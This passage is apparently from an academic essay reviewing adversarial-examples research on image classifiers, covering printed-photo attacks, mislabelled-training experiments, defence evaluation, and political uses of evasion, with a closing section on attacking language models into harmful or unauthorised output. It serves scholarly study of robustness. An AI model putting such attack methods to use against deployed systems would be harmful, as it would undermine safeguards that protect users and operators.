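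In an earlier paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. When the pictures had been altered with the fast method and the same limit of 16, it classified only 36.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 79.8% for photographs of the unaltered pictures. A subtler iterative attack cut accuracy to 1% on the digital pictures but only to 60% on the photographs.

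The three write in the language of a contest: "Sometimes the attacker wins, and sometimes the machine learning model wins". They close by hoping for effective defences.

Roberge and Castelle's objection to looking "upstream" for the cause of a harm also bears on explainable AI, research that tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people. *Cultural Gradients and the Sociotechnics of Data* counts calls for transparency among the demands that prompt such searches.

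### What a defence has to show

By 2019, researchers had broken so many defences that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote a guide to testing them, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They state that most papers proposing defences are "quickly shown to be incorrect". Two of the nine authors, Goodfellow and Kurakin, had worked on the earlier papers.

They ask anyone who proposes a defence to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, a researcher might claim that a defence holds against an attacker who knows every weight in the network but can't change any pixel by more than a stated amount. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often unfalsifiable or trivially false, because an unrestricted attacker could replace the picture.

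The defenders then have to attack their own work. They should study why the new defence might stop an attack and design one that gets around it, since standard attacks were tuned to older defences and aren't enough. They should also report accuracy on ordinary inputs. Finally, they should release their code and trained models, because researchers who examined a group of defences from 2018 had spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

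Even all this can't prove that a defence works. Robustness is "a negative goal", in the guide's phrase, because it requires that no attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Mathematical proofs are possible for some networks, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these generally cover only a specific set of inputs.

The guide gives three reasons for doing this research: to defend against real attackers, to find rare failures, and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary whichever reason applies. They also note that real attackers may have little financial motive to fool self-driving cars,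 one of the field's favourite examples.

The guide supports Lepage-Richer more strongly than the earlier papers do. In Goodfellow's paper, the opponent was one interpretation of an equation. In the guide, a researcher knows that a defence works only to the extent that a determined effort to defeat it has failed, even where no enemy is likely. However, this is the researcher's knowledge about a network. The network's own way of classifying pictures is not adversarial in ordinary training.

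The guide also weakens the idea that researchers expected a technical fix. It is meant to lead to better defences, but most of it is about making failure harder to overlook.

### Spam filters and the question of descent

The main historical objection to Lepage-Richer is that the field has other origins. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call the belief that adversarial machine learning began in 2014 the "primary misconception". They date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied how spammers could evade filters that learn from examples. A few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems more generally, and by 2007 the subject had its own workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

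These researchers faced real adversaries, spammers, so they didn't have to assume one. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. Around 2005, spammers began putting the text inside images. Once filters could extract that text, the spammers added random noise to make it harder to read. They fit Wiener's description of a Manichaean opponent, who changes tactics when found out, and researchers needed no theory of knowledge to study them. Biggio and Roli advise designers to anticipate such an opponent, under the rule "know your adversary", and quote Sun Tzu in support.

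The early papers on neural networks by Goodfellow and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio, and Huang and colleagues cite no work on spam or computer security. In their history, Biggio and Roli say that the researchers in this area worked independently and rediscovered what security researchers already knew. The connection first appears in 2016, when both papers by Kurakin and colleagues cite Dalvi, and it is explicit in the 2019 guide. So computer security explains the later methods, such as threat models, better than it explains the first experiments.

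The documentary evidence for a link to cybernetics is weaker. Neither the three early papers nor the 2016 paper on printed pictures cites McCulloch or Wiener. The shared word "adversary" doesn't make up for this, since people also use it in law, chess and war.

Carlini and colleagues also cite a source older than cybernetics. They base their assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works on a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, 60 years before McCulloch and Pitts published their network. By then, cryptographers were already judging their knowledge of a cipher by what an informed enemy could do to it.

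Lepage-Richer's best reply would be that security and cybernetics are overlapping influences rather than competing ones. Both drew on military research during and after the Second World War, and some people worked in both. Claude Shannon, whose 1938 paper on switching circuits is in the chapter's reference list, worked on cryptography and anti-aircraft fire control during the war. Computer security could therefore be one route by which a wartime way of thinking reached machine learning, without anyone needing to cite Wiener. An indirect route would be enough to justify the abstract's modest verb, "informs".

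The reply is plausible, but it needs a history that includes cryptography and computer security, and apart from the 2019 guide, the chapter's reference list includes no work on either. That history would also make neural networks less central. The spam filters of 2004 were linear classifiers, and the researchers who attacked them assumed the same kind of opponent, so an epistemology with this origin would belong to machine learning in general.

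## Whether the vulnerability is a defect, a limit or another kind of knowledge

Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples a flaw to fix, while Gu and Rigazio came to think they were unavoidable. Both groups assumed that the network was making the mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) disputed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that a perturbation often changes a real pattern in the picture that helps predict the label but that people can't see. If so, the limit on knowledge is partly in the human observer.

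### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from a picture x. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that f averages zero over all pictures. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over pictures. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. A useful feature that fails this second test is "non-robust". For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the texture just as it does for using the ears, even though a tiny change to the pixels could erase the texture.

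To show that such features exist, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each picture in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they picked a new class at random. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to the new class, then changed the label to match. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

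In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be relabelled as a cat. A network that learned from the visible animal would then mislabel real dogs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures, including those from a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
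| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result is lower but more surprising, because everything a person can see in those training pictures points to the wrong answer. The network must have learned from the perturbations, so a perturbation towards "cat" contains something that real pictures of cats also contain.

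This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar pictures pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed new labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that don't use these patterns, and that a network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from those examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features aren't real features, because if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Helping with one labelling task may not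 be enough for something to count as knowledge.

Even with these reservations, the experiment is awkward for Lepage-Richer, because it suggests that training against an adversary stops a network from using evidence that helps it predict correctly. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon, because people choose which changes to a picture shouldn't matter. A network that resists the adversary uses less predictive information, but its judgements are closer to what people expect. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that while a network relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of its output can be both meaningful to people and faithful to how the network works.

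Lepage-Richer could reply that the researchers learned about these patterns by attacking a network. That is fair, but it defends his account only as it applies to the researchers' knowledge, not the network's.

### Green emeralds and lens flares

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the patterns help with prediction and asks whether a science should rely on them. He connects this question with Nelson Goodman's riddle about learning from experience. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements predict different colours after the date.

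W. V. Quine answered that evolution has made some similarities, such as greenness, stand out to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. This gives us a practical reason to trust our sense of similarity, but it doesn't show that every other way of grouping things must fail. A neural network has no such evolutionary history, and it may group pictures in ways that seem as odd to us as "grue" yet still predict the labels of new pictures correctly.

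The analogy needs some care because the new pictures in these tests come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they are more like emeralds examined before the date. A perturbed picture is closer to an emerald examined after that date, when the two ways of grouping give different answers.

Buckner warns against concluding that a pattern is real just because it is useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph gives information about the position and brightness of the light source, but its shape depends heavily on the lens. It is an artefact, which is neither random noise nor a feature of the scene. Some patterns that networks use could similarly be by-products of how they process pictures.

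Buckner suggests that researchers find out which design choices produce which patterns, and check whether very different methods detect the same ones. They could also intervene on a pattern and see whether anything else in the world changes. Transfer between networks isn't necessarily the independent check he wants, because two networks with similar components could share an artefact. He admits that until researchers know what causes an artefact, they won't know which part of the design to vary.

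Whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want from it. Buckner gives the example of the director J. J. Abrams, who deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares.

If Buckner is right, some adversarial examples mark a limit that research could remove without changing the network. Photographers still get lens flares, but they don't mistake them for objects because they know what causes them. Such adversarial examples are closer to Wiener's Augustinian devil, which loses its power once someone understands it, than to an opponent who has to be beaten repeatedly.

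### Errors without an adversary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, attribute the closeness of adversarial examples to the original pictures to a more ordinary failure, the mistakes networks make on pictures with random noise. In high dimensions, even a low error rate under noise implies that some errors lie very close to the original picture.

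For a linear classifier, the distance d from a picture to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise added to each pixel value, and μ is the error rate under that noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts the error rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, about −2.33 for an error rate of 1%. At that error rate, with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

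A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values, so noise of this strength typically moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The classifier gets 99% of these noisy pictures right, yet it misclassifies a picture less than a twentieth as far from the original. Random noise rarely produces such an error because almost none of the noise points in the direction that causes it.

Neural networks aren't linear, but most pictures came close to this prediction when Ford and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training on noisy pictures also pushed the nearest errors further away, though less than adversarial training did. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) places this work among several theories that derive adversarial examples from ordinary error.

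The noise explanation and the one based on non-robust features can both be true. The noise explanation predicts how far away the errors are, while Ilyas and colleagues use non-robust features to explain why a network is sensitive to changes in particular directions.

Neither account depends on there being an adversary, because the errors exist before anyone looks for them. A trained network also doesn't change when someone finds one. In Wiener's terms, the attacker is like a physicist, who studies something that doesn't adapt, and only the defender may face a Manichaean devil, an opponent who adapts.

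In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examine whether defenders really face such an adversary. They found more than fifty papers with much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real situation in which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable and couldn't find a convincing one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream boxing matches can crop the video to evade detection, since their viewers don't mind.

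An attacker could leave the picture unchanged and wait for an ordinary mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits by altering only the background, which left the digits readable. The network got all of these pictures wrong. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

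Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find and repeat them, and that a defence may be worth its drawbacks if attacks are common enough. In one comparison, a defended network was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Wiener's Manichaean devil will use any trick, unlike an attacker who obeys a limit on pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues share Wiener's objection to guarding against tricks that nobody will play, but they want researchers to study real attackers, whereas he wanted scientists to be naive about nature. Their survey gives Lepage-Richer good evidence that the field assumed its adversary. It also suggests that researchers often did so for convenience, since a fixed limit makes results easy to measure and compare.

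### When the adversary is a citizen

The word "adversary" also implies a judgement about who is in the right. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that the person trying to fool a facial recognition system may be a protester avoiding identification. A researcher might attack a system to test whether it discriminates, and someone else might do so to learn whether a company used their photograph, which could help them sue.

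Lepage-Richer quotes a 2019 announcement in which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, said machine learning must be safe and "incapable of being deceived", without specifying who might deceive it or whom it should be safe from. DARPA's interest gives Lepage-Richer a modern counterpart to the military backing for Wiener's predictor, but having similar sponsors doesn't show that two fields share a theory of knowledge.

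Albert and colleagues describe how fixing the vulnerability could make things worse for the people a system watches. In their example, a state uses facial recognition against a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks. The state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces, so the protesters wear clothing with patterns designed to confuse it. Eventually the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead. Engineers would count each of the state's steps as a successful defence, but to the protesters the state is the Manichaean opponent, because it changes its methods whenever they find a way around them.

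Albert and colleagues recognise that the same weakness could protect a bank robber, so they don't propose leaving every system open to attack. They ask companies to look into how customers will use a system before making it harder to fool, and to refuse some customers.

The media theorists Pasquinelli and Joler (2020), in *The Nooscope manifested*, go further and treat the technical limit as political. They regard a trained network as an instrument that distorts data as it compresses them, much as an imperfect lens distorts light. Their example is Inception v3, a 92-megabyte image classifier trained on about 150 gigabytes of ImageNet pictures. They argue that such a model can't recognise anything truly new because it can only apply patterns from the past. They compare adversarial examples, which exploit this limit, to the *sabot*, the wooden shoe that gave sabotage its name.

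Their argument combines two different failures. They write that attackers design adversarial examples by knowing what a machine has never seen. That fits a strange obstacle on the road, which may confuse a network because it is unfamiliar. But the experiment with wrong labels suggests that many perturbations, perhaps including the turtle's, work by adding patterns that were common in the training data. The political argument doesn't depend on the cause, since protesters can use any difference between human and machine perception.

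Pasquinelli and Joler also call hacking "an important method of knowledge production". This is close to what Lepage-Richer means by an adversarial epistemology, but Pasquinelli and Joler recommend it, as critics of the AI industry. The engineers who build neural networks are therefore not the only people who think one learns about a system by trying to break it.

### What the inevitability theorems assume

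Gu and Rigazio used experiments to argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable, and mathematicians have since proved versions of this claim. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises one such result. If points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube, then for any classifier that divides the space into a few classes, none of them negligibly small, most points lie close to a point in another class.

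The reason is a property of high-dimensional geometry. If the equator of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions separates two classes, more than 99.99% of the surface lies within 0.1 of that boundary, so a small step takes almost any point into the other class. No other division into equal halves would leave less of the surface this close to the boundary. This applies to any classifier, including a neural network or a person.

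The theorem's assumptions may not hold for real pictures, which aren't spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't apply if the pictures in a class are "localized", meaning roughly that they are concentrated in a small enough region. A robust classifier might then exist, but localization doesn't guarantee one, because different classes could still lie too close together. Checking whether real pictures are localized in this sense is generally impractical.

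*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) calls the question in its title ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, how much an adversary may change an input and how that change is measured. This is an epistemic limit in Lepage-Richer's sense, but its size depends partly on the rules people set for the adversary.

The theoretical limit also seems too small to explain most of the errors. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limit for standard image collections and found that, in most settings, the best networks of the time made far more errors under attack than the limit required. As further evidence, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes that people seem to classify pictures robustly with few errors. The obstacle could instead be a shortage of training data or the amount of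 computation needed to find a robust classifier, and in either case the vulnerability could still be repairable.

### How far repair has come

Efforts to repair the vulnerability have made measurable progress. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

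In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the best of four leading robust models classified 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 62.3% under attack. Ten years earlier, an adversarially trained network from Kurakin and colleagues classified 1.5% correctly under an iterative attack. These figures overstate the improvement, because the earlier attack could change each pixel value by up to 16, compared with 4 in the newer test.

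The repair also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary model for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 0.5% of them, while the most robust one misclassifies 6.4%. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the same limit on changes, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The difference was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, although many of those comparisons used a stand-in for the exact design. We would expect this loss if adversarial training makes networks ignore useful patterns, but a shortage of training data could also cause it.

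If robust networks no longer relied on patterns that people can't see, they should classify pictures more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 computer-generated pictures, each designed to make two robust networks disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures designed for it. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because people had to choose one of two opposite answers, so exactly one network matched them each time.

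Their test of 17 other robust models avoids this problem because they hadn't used those models to make the pictures. These models' answers matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small perturbations therefore only partly aligns a network's categories with people's, at least on pictures chosen to be difficult.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that even robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that newer problems are harder. Many researchers now study language models, where an attacker looks for text that leads the model to produce something harmful or do something its user didn't authorise. With an image classifier, researchers can tell from a wrong label that an attack worked, use a fixed limit to define which attacks count, and follow the gradient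 to search for the worst case. With a language model, people may disagree about what is harmful, almost any text could be an attack, and human experts often find weaknesses that automated searches miss. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, much as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. They agree that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can define it precisely. But for scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with clear rules, like the small perturbations that Gilmer and colleagues found unrealistic. Their concern applies to any knowledge that depends on an adversary, because a failed attack is weak evidence if nobody can tell how thorough it was.
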